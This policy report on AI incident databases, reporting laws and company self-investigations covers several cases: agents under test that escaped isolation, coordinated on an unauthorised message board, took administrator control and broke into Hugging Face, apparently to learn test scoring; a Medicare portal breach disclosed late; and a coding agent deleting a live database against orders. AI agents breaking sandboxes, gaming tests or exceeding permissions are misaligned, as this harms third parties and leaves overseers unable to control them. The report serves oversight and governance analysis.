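In most recorded incidents, nobody seems to have paid anything. Xiao and colleagues studied 1,060 incidents added before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a public repository run by volunteers. They read 200 incidents closely and grouped the responses into ten types under four goals (acknowledgement, attribution, remedy and reform). They then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to look for each type in all 1,060.

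| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Any acknowledgement | 54% |
| Any attribution (an investigation or lawsuit) | 47% |
| Any remedy | 15% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Any reform | 28% |
| Changes to the AI's design or development | 11% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 4% |

"Acknowledgement" here mostly means a public statement by the company or person responsible, even if that statement is a denial or an excuse. "Remedy" covers punishment as well as compensation, so a fine that went entirely to the state counts as one.

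These percentages come from news reports, so they overrepresent prominent cases and miss private settlements and changes that companies made quietly. The language model also made mistakes, agreeing with human coders on 87% of judgements about responses. Even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the count of a rare response. If only 40 incidents led to compensation, and the model found 35 of them but wrongly tagged 3% of the other 1,020, it would report about 66, close to the 65 in the study, and nearly half would be wrong. The true share could therefore be well below 6%, or above it if many settlements are private.

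These totals also cannot show whether paying victims makes a company more likely to redesign its product. Compensation followed 65 incidents and design changes followed 112. If the two were unrelated, about seven incidents would have had both by chance, too few for much of a comparison.

In 2015 an American consumer regulator ordered two related background-check companies, General Information Services and e-Backgroundchecks.com, to pay $10.5 million to people harmed by inaccurate reports and to revise how they matched records to people with common names. The data supplier in the benefits case had documented the same matching fault and left it alone. Because the regulator required the companies to change their matching, the case is better evidence for attaching conditions to a payment than for payment on its own.

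### Who feels the cost

Taxpayers have borne nearly all the cost of the three scandals. The Dutch officials who enforced the all-or-nothing rule lost none of their budget to the redress operation. The Dutch student grants agency kept using its risk profile while the finance ministry was already paying families, and the government later set aside €61 million of public money for the affected students. Large public bills attract attention from parliaments and finance ministries, which may make ministers more careful about the next proposal. But the Australian government introduced the aged-care tool after it had already refunded Robodebt.

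Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, accepted in 2024 that it had a moral obligation to contribute to redress. In 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging it to make an interim payment "immediately", according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). The Post Office had gone on paying Fujitsu to run the system. In Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its chair, Nigel Railton, says that "lots of people made choices over two decades". That is true, but it makes it hard to decide how much each party should pay.

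Delay weakens the incentive to prevent harm even when the right company pays. The Post Office introduced Horizon in 1999, but most of the redress has been paid since 2024. A company that discounts future costs by 8% a year treats 100 million due in 20 years as about 21 million today, and the managers who made the decision will probably have left by then.

Making designers pay can also backfire. The whooping cough vaccine lawsuits targeted the right companies, but the main result was that most stopped making the vaccine. To avoid this, companies should have to pay only for harm that their product caused and that they can reduce.

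The benefits agency could arrange this in its contracts. Redress of 2,000 for each of the 15,680 people would cost 31.4 million. The agency could pay it from its own budget in the year of the harm and recover part from the integrator. An integrator with a 3 million contract could not afford much of that, so it would need insurance. Before covering the integrator, an insurer would have good reason to ask what happens to a person's payment when the score is high.

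## Public records of AI incidents

Before quoting a price, the integrator's insurer would want to know how often similar products have stopped payments to people who were owed them. Several organisations publish collections of AI incidents, from which the insurer could learn that this kind of failure has happened, and sometimes how. It could not work out how often, because most entries depend on a journalist or researcher having noticed the incident. Lawmakers have begun to make companies report incidents themselves, but these rules mostly cover the largest developers or the gravest harms.

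### Five collections

People compile the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) Repository. AIAAIC began in 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and is now open to the public. The OECD's own monitor is automated, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that reclassifies the AI Incident Database's entries and collects none of its own. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest collection, which covers only AI agents.

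| Collection | Source of entries | What counts | Who checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a published source | Alleged harm or near harm in which AI played a part | Two editors | Risks and patterns without a specific event |
| AIAAIC | Its own editors and the public | Incidents and controversies | Editors, by hand | Events that never became public |
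| OECD monitor | A news feed | Harm, or events that could plausibly lead to it | Language models | Whatever the news outlets missed |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | Same as the database | A language model, with human spot checks | Same as the database |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories | Agent failures and demonstrated weaknesses | Two people | Deepfakes, bias audits, and models that rank people or decide eligibility |

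The benefits model decides whose file gets a closer look, so it would probably fall outside the last of these altogether.

The AI Incident Database has the best-documented procedure. Somebody submits a link to an article, court filing or official notice. An editor first checks whether the event already has an entry, because ten articles, a lawsuit and a recall can all be about the same crash. For a new entry, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped to cause it, a harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one adequate source. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The editor then writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the developer, the deployer,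 the people harmed and the system.

The editors interpret "near harm" narrowly. They count a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. An engineer at another company might learn as much from the second case, though.

The AI Incident Database's two editors do not investigate whether an allegation is true, and they have limited time. The database credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with submitting 902 new incidents, about half of the total, so its coverage depends heavily on what one person finds.

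The OECD's monitor compiles its records automatically from news articles. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model filters out events unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as severity from three of the articles. The OECD does not verify the news reports, and it is still developing a way for people to submit incidents directly.

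Kumar and colleagues were stricter about evidence. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation from it that showed the event had happened. They kept 52 unsupported leads out of the registry. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels, so the review was not independent.

### Why the counts are not rates

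According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), raw incident counts mix together how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how likely somebody is to notice and report the harm.

Suppose companies use a kind of AI model for 10 million decisions in one year, and one decision in 10,000 harms somebody. Journalists report 2% of the 1,000 harms, so a database gains 20 entries. The next year, companies use improved models for 40 million decisions, and one in 20,000 causes harm. Journalists, now more interested, report 3% of the 2,000 harms, so the database gains 60 entries. The number of new entries has tripled, while the number of harms has doubled and the risk per decision has halved. An insurer who set premiums by the number of entries would raise them even though the models had become safer.

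Separating these trends requires estimating harm and use independently. Specialised sources may be more representative than news-based ones, but they exist for only some kinds of harm. The OECD's paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* avoids part of the problem by comparing each theme's share of media coverage, which measures what journalists write about.

Percentages within a collection can mislead too. In the Agent Incident Registry, 184 of the 487 records (38%) involved actual harm. That might look like the chance that a faulty agent hurts somebody, but it mostly reflects who reported what:

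| How the event became known | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and attempts in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failures with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weaknesses reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstrations | 86 | 3 |

If security researchers published another 200 demonstrations next year, the share of entries involving harm would fall even though agents would be no safer. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

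### Harm that arrives slowly

Journalists notice a car crash more readily than a stopped benefit payment. Suppose a self-driving taxi hits three people and local newspapers report every case, while a benefits model wrongly flags 15,680 people and newspapers report one case in 5,000. Each system then has about three stories, so the two would look equally harmful in an incident database. If a reporter later uncovers the whole benefits scandal, the database's editors might reasonably merge its stories into one entry, which would make the benefits model look safer than the taxi.

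The databases' definitions of an incident add to the problem. Atherton and McGregor class studies that find a pattern but identify no particular cases as "issues", which the AI Incident Database holds separately from incidents. A statistician who showed that the model flagged too many honest people, without naming any of them, would have documented an issue. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of issues two years after the database's launch. AIAAIC defines an incident as a "sudden" event, which may exclude harms that build up gradually. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, after which its software is likely to treat further coverage as a separate event, so it would probably split Robodebt, which was in the news for years, into several events.

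Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that their database may underrepresent harms that happen inside private organisations or "as ordinary administration", a description that fits the benefits case. They also expect it to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting.

Developers' automated monitoring cannot be relied on to detect every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also note that when effects are diffuse, the people affected may be the only ones able to detect them, and that there is little work on how to help the public report what they see.

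### Missing causes

A developer who wants to avoid someone else's mistake needs to know what caused it. Public records of AI incidents are weakest on causes, partly because their designers disagree about what a report is for. Sidhu and colleagues found that under the European Commission's draft form, the initial report covers little more than what went wrong and the likely cause, and root causes are left to the final report. The OECD's form includes detailed causal categories from the start. The Commission's questions about who was harmed focus on users, which in the benefits case means the caseworker rather than the claimants, who never used the model.

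The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for classifying incidents by cause or harm, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. The MIT tracker aims to classify every entry with a language model. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the same ten incidents to provide a standard for judging the models. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored only 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best model matched the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications, after the team had improved its instructions using those same ten incidents. A model can perhaps replace the second expert, but the experts agreed so little on severity that matching them there is a low standard.

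The Agent Incident Registry covers mechanisms better. Its records have fields for how the incident began, what the agent had permission to do and which safeguard failed, and anything the source does not establish is marked as unknown. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse safeguard performance statistically because too few sources described it. Journalists and security researchers usually can't see this information, and the people with access to it work for the company.

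### What companies must report

Legal reporting duties could obtain that information, and several now exist.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
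| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
| US federal practices, October 2026 | Developers who choose to | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary |

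The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act treats systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, so wrongly stopping 15,680 people's payments might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights. The developer has to report serious incidents, but would first have to hear about the problem from an agency that counts its appeals in another department. The reporting duty is also largely untried. The National Law Review reported that a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

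California's definition is much narrower. It covers four events:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

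All but one of the categories in California's definition of a reportable AI incident require that someone has already been harmed. New York has adopted the same definition, though an earlier version of its law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. In the past year AI agents have broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, but none of these breakouts has clearly met the state threshold, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). No federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts either. Federal hacking law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and when an agent acts by itself there may be no such person.

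In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices that go further than the state laws in one respect. Under these practices, a "control incident" happens when an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do and so weakens the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026), the agencies also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. A developer that did all of this would be changing its practice in the sense used here. But the definition excludes systems that do what their operators want, so it would not cover the benefits model.

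### What companies tell investors

Listed companies in the United States have an older duty to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading them. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how many known AI incidents appear in these companies' filings. They matched 307 of the 1,389 AI Incident Database entries dated from 2019 to 2026 to one of 21 US-listed companies. More than half of the 307 involved Alphabet or Meta. They then searched each company's filings from the 12 months after the incident.

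Only four of the 307 incidents appeared in the filings as specific events. Three more appeared only through a related legal consequence. For 278 incidents, the filings contained general language about AI risk, but that language matched both the technology and the kind of harm in only 84 cases. The disclosed incidents mostly had large financial effects or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving taxi business. The severity of the harm seemed to have little effect on disclosure, since companies disclosed only two of the 42 most severe incidents.

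The lack of disclosure does not show that anyone broke the law, because an incident can seriously harm a person without mattering to shareholders. The sample also leaves out 243 incidents involving private companies and depends on what the AI Incident Database had recorded. But the result held up in a series of checks. When the five companies with the most incidents were excluded, 92.5% of the remaining incidents still went undisclosed.

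A less strict test is whether companies warn investors about the kind of harm that later occurs. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and studies 1,901 incidents for which there were company filings from before and after. In half of them, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to things like the supply of news or democratic processes. In one case missing from the filings, a change to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Language models did most of the classifying, but their results closely matched a human checker's.

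Both studies suggest that companies report a harm in their filings when it costs them money. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that regulators could make other harms matter to investors by holding companies accountable for them, or that companies should have to disclose effects on the public even when these cost them nothing. The redress schemes could also lead to more reporting if a benefits agency recovered part of its bill from the integrator, which would then have a cost to record in its accounts.

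### GovAI's proposals

The most detailed recent plan for reforming the reporting laws is *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which GovAI, an AI governance think tank, published in September 2026. It makes seven recommendations. Two would widen what developers report to include near misses and incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Three would improve investigations by having independent investigators examine sufficiently serious events, specifying what data developers must preserve, and making it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source. The sixth would pilot a safe harbour for candid, early reports. The seventh would require developers to plan fixes, with checks that they made them and lessons shared across the industry.

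Data preservation may be the most urgent of these, since no later investigator can recover a log that a developer has deleted. The follow-up requirement most directly affects how developers build the next system. The EU currently requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers, so a developer can comply with the reporting rules without anyone learning from the incident except the developer itself and the office that receives the report.

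GovAI's plan is for developers of the most advanced models, so it would do little for the benefits case, where a modest-sized company sold an ordinary model. Extending it to every such company would produce a huge number of near-miss reports that somebody would have to read. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same disagreement over mandatory reporting in general. Reporting everything burdens companies and authorities, but harms that seem trivial individually may be serious in aggregate.

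### Who should see a candid report

The dispute over the safe harbour is about who may use a report. Hoefer points out that a good report states what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need this information, and so do plaintiffs and prosecutors. Companies that expect a report to be used against them will write less or have a lawyer write it.

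The case against secrecy is that publicity itself puts pressure on companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Companies that can choose when to report incidents have not always done so promptly. OpenAI, for example, took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare portal.

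Keeping a report out of court is different from keeping it from the public, though the two sides often argue as if they were a single choice. American crash investigators publish their conclusions, and the law stops anyone from using them in a lawsuit for damages. The EU does nearly the reverse with AI, where the authority that can penalise the company reads the report but the public and other developers do not. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. The EU's arrangement seems the worst of these for learning, because companies have a reason to say little and only the authority can read what they do say.

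Removing names from incident reports, as NASA does for pilots, would work less well for AI. Thousands of pilots could have misread a given chart, but only a handful of companies could report an unreleased model escaping its test environment, and anyone in the field might guess which company it was.

A workable compromise would follow the aviation rule. Claimants could not use the company's own analysis of the causes in damages suits, but a version of it would be published, and courts could still obtain the logs and emails. If the protection covered those too, the programme director could keep her buried memo from the claimants by attaching it to an incident report. Criminal liability is a harder problem, because immunity from lawsuits alone will not reassure a company whose staff may have committed crimes. GovAI is right to call for a pilot, since nobody has measured whether legal protection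 makes AI companies report more. The results would still be hard to interpret, because report counts would be as ambiguous as NASA's.

### Has an entry ever changed a system?

No published case seems to show a developer changing a system because of an entry in one of these collections. The AI Incident Database invites product developers to search it so that "they may avoid making similar mistakes", but this is a hope rather than a finding. The MIT team mentions that *Time* magazine and the *World Disasters Report* have used its tracker, but both are written for the public.

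The closest thing to direct evidence that these records affect AI development concerns testing. Kumar and colleagues report that people are using the Agent Incident Registry's records as starting points for simulated attacks on agents. They also compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent. All of these cases involve an attacker, but the registry includes 92 failures without one. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. A developer whose agent passed every InjecAgent test would learn nothing about this kind of failure. If test designers add such cases, the registry will have changed development practice, though that would not mean any product had been repaired.

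Even if the collections worked well, evidence of it would be hard to find. An entry usually follows news coverage, so the company responsible already knows about the failure, and any fix probably owes more to reporters, customers or regulators than to the entry. The same applies to the design changes that Xiao and colleagues counted after about a tenth of incidents. Companies also tend to describe how they stopped the immediate problem. In one response in the AI Incident Database, Facebook explained in detail how it dealt with a network of manipulative accounts, but not how it would prevent another.

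The collections could matter more to other developers, who might read an entry and add a test without anyone outside knowing. The evidence is better for other kinds of publicity. The mine operators had to publish their own safety records, and Allmendinger and colleagues also cite AI companies that narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made those gaps public. In both cases readers could see how a named company was performing, which they cannot learn from a list of news stories.

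Developers could easily show which of their tests came from these records. The Agent Incident Registry gives every record a permanent number, and a developer could write that number beside any test it added because of the record. An inspector could then check years later whether the developer still runs the test.

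## Investigations of AI developers' own incidents

AI companies have logs that public databases lack, and in 2026 some of them began publishing detailed accounts of their own incidents. The most detailed account covers a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, coordinated with one another without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI also let outside researchers read some of the agents' records.

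Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible and told Hugging Face, which had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an outside assessment written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

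### The warnings OpenAI missed

In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity took down a shared software service. Responders found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service with tighter access and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

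OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or its significance, although an OpenAI team had seen it in use nearly six weeks earlier. This is a structural fault like the one in the benefits case, where the appeals that would have exposed the problem went to a department that counted them separately.

OpenAI's account may be incomplete. It describes the decision of 27 June in one sentence and doesn't explain what the on-call staff knew, who could have overruled them, or what would have been lost by stopping the test. An investigator trained at the NTSB would probably start with those questions. Without the answers, a reader can't tell whether the decision was careless or was reasonable given partial information.

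OpenAI's judgement of its own response differs slightly between two documents it published on the same day. In the technical report, it writes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it writes "should have", which admits a failure.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its terms:

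- Two METR employees and the Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits.
- They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.
- OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.
- Both sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and whether they hid it. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed.
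- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR could describe the terms and state whether it thought anything important was missing.

The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR had proposed that investigations like this should also examine whether the behaviour was part of a pattern and how it arose in training. This investigation covered neither question, although the answers would probably matter most to anyone building the next model.

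OpenAI's technical report mostly explains the break-in as a search for answers to the test, though OpenAI's summary also mentions the scoring. METR, an outside group, read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that they already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that their cheating would pass. The difference affects the remedy because, if METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the break-in.

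The researchers also checked whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant records. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they listed this as a limitation in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196. They then took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. This check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so OpenAI would have had to remove an agent's messages as well as its transcript to hide it.

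The amount of material was a bigger problem, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments and nobody could have read them all in six days. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis, and it made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers saw no sign that the model was misleading them but could not rule it out.

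METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The company decided whether to let METR investigate, whereas in aviation the investigators decide whether the manufacturer can take part.

Critics focused on what the agreement left out. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the researchers had done a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the exact instructions the company gave the agents. She found it less technical than Hugging Face's account of 29 July, which included code and evidence from its systems.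 Hugging Face's account is also valuable because OpenAI did not control it.

### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts the necessary evidence into three groups so that an investigator can distinguish between faults in how a developer built the system, faults in the task or tools, and errors the agent made during the task.

| Evidence | What it includes | What the outsiders had for Hugging Face |
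|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Instructions, information the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions, times | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, but no times for individual actions |
| System documents and access | Version, settings, training methods, record of changes, use of the model itself | No use of the main model, and OpenAI removed some details of its training |
| Tool records | Which tools, what they permitted, their state before and after, errors | A copy of the message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |

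The logs were the strongest part, but more than 7% of the transcripts contained small entries that agents had faked while experimenting. The paper also warns that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process behind its actions, so METR's account of the agents' aims is less certain than its account of what they did.

Evidence from system documents was the weakest. Investigators would need the record of training changes to explain why these models behaved as they did, and only OpenAI has examined it. OpenAI reported that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the main model's training runs. No outsider has published a check of that analysis.

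METR also could not rerun the incident, as Uber had rerun the Tempe crash, because OpenAI had encrypted the main model and blocked access to it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. This is a sensible safety measure, and it preserves the evidence, so a regulator with the right powers could still ask for access.

The message board is also imperfect evidence. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of computers running the software that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

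For ordinary use of AI agents, the paper recommends that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation becomes necessary. When the paper appeared in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. If a company took two months to notice an incident, logs kept for only 30 days would already be gone.

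### What OpenAI changed and who can check it

OpenAI announced a long list of changes. Outsiders can verify only some of them.

| Change | Who could verify it |
|---|---|
| Reported the software flaws to JFrog, the company that makes the program, and helped to check the repairs | JFrog |
| Paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold | The public can see late releases, but not what caused them |
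| Teaches models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible | Anyone can test released models, but not internal ones |
| Isolates high-risk tests more strictly from the internet and other systems | An outside security team with permission to attack the system |
| Monitors models' reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Someone with access to internal records |
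| Expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was false | Someone with access to the alert log |
| Is writing clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test | Anyone, if OpenAI publishes them |

The 30-minute rule responds most directly to the mistake of 27 June. Staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. An inspector could check the rule by counting alerts. If the log showed 40 severe alerts in a year, of which staff had dismissed 25 as false within half an hour and paused the work for 12, the inspector would ask about the other three and review a sample of the 25. OpenAI has not announced that anyone outside the company will do this. It is also unclear whether the June alert would have counted as severe.

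According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But during the investigation OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would detect an unfamiliar failure. Before July, OpenAI already monitored many other uses of its models in this way, but not these tests. Uber had made a similar choice when it disabled its Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving.

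OpenAI had published a similar account once before, about a much milder fault. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. It explained that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have made the model too flattering, which makes the episode a small example of the problem of many hands. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, that it had no specific pre-release test for flattery, and that it had released the update anyway because people who tried it liked it. It promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. Users noticed the fault because it was in a public product, and anyone can still check ChatGPT for flattery, but nobody outside OpenAI can run such checks on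 an unreleased model in a test environment.

### Officials and an unreleased model

The breach showed that reporting law barely covers models that a company is still testing. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

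In the European Union, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains, the duty to report serious incidents begins once a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of the breach. In October the European Commission, whose AI Office enforces the rules, sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose own models had breached three organisations during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The AI Act exempts research, but lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure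 to assess risk during internal research.

American states have relied on their general powers. California's attorney general announced an investigation, Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. The preservation demand may be the most useful of these steps, because emails about the decision of 27 June would show what the on-call staff knew, which METR's agreement did not cover.

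### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI found the breach itself but told Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, only on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach and about a month after finding it. The Australian public heard about it two weeks later.

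Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay. OpenAI apologised. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), it said its review had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. *Breached!* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised. Emails and texts later revealed delays and worries inside the Australian government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By November the government was planning tougher rules for AI.

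Australia relied on OpenAI to tell it about the breach and, at first, to assure it that patients' records were safe. Hugging Face was in a stronger position because it had itself detected the intrusion into its systems.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | About a month before notice |
| Victim told | 20 July | 10 September |
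| Public told of OpenAI's role | 21 July | About 24 September |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, when a breach was already public and the victim was searching for the culprit. In the Medicare case, nobody outside was looking. Two cases prove little, but the difference fits the economic model of self-reporting, in which silence is more tempting when detection is unlikely.

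### Nineteen cases and the ones nobody found

Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th, most of them from May or June. OpenAI may have found more cases from those months because it searched them more thoroughly, not because its agents behaved worse. After the July breach, it went back through millions of records from earlier training and tests.

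The list makes one of OpenAI's earlier conclusions harder to accept. In August the company called the Hugging Face breach an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. METR could not test this because its agreement did not cover whether there was a wider pattern. But several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

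OpenAI also missed a case. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in May, and outside researchers discovered it. OpenAI then filed a report with the EU. A company can list only the incidents that its monitoring catches or that outsiders report to it. A developer with poor monitoring will therefore have a short list, and regulators would be wrong to treat that as a good record.

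In the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta also announced that their models had broken into real systems during testing, Axios reported. In October, Anthropic disclosed further cases, including one involving visa forms and another involving a false tip to the police.

### How far to trust a company's account

A company's account is most credible where it harms the company. OpenAI gained nothing by revealing that its training had rewarded the behaviour the company was trying to prevent, and state investigators were certain to read the admission. Other developers can act on the admission by checking whether their own training rewards models for getting round a broken tool.

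The account is less reliable on management. Companies choose which decisions to explain, usually with lawyers involved. OpenAI's outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, worked for its outside lawyers, which in the United States can keep the experts' work confidential in later lawsuits. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents like this one, and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees its safety practices. It has not promised to publish the review.

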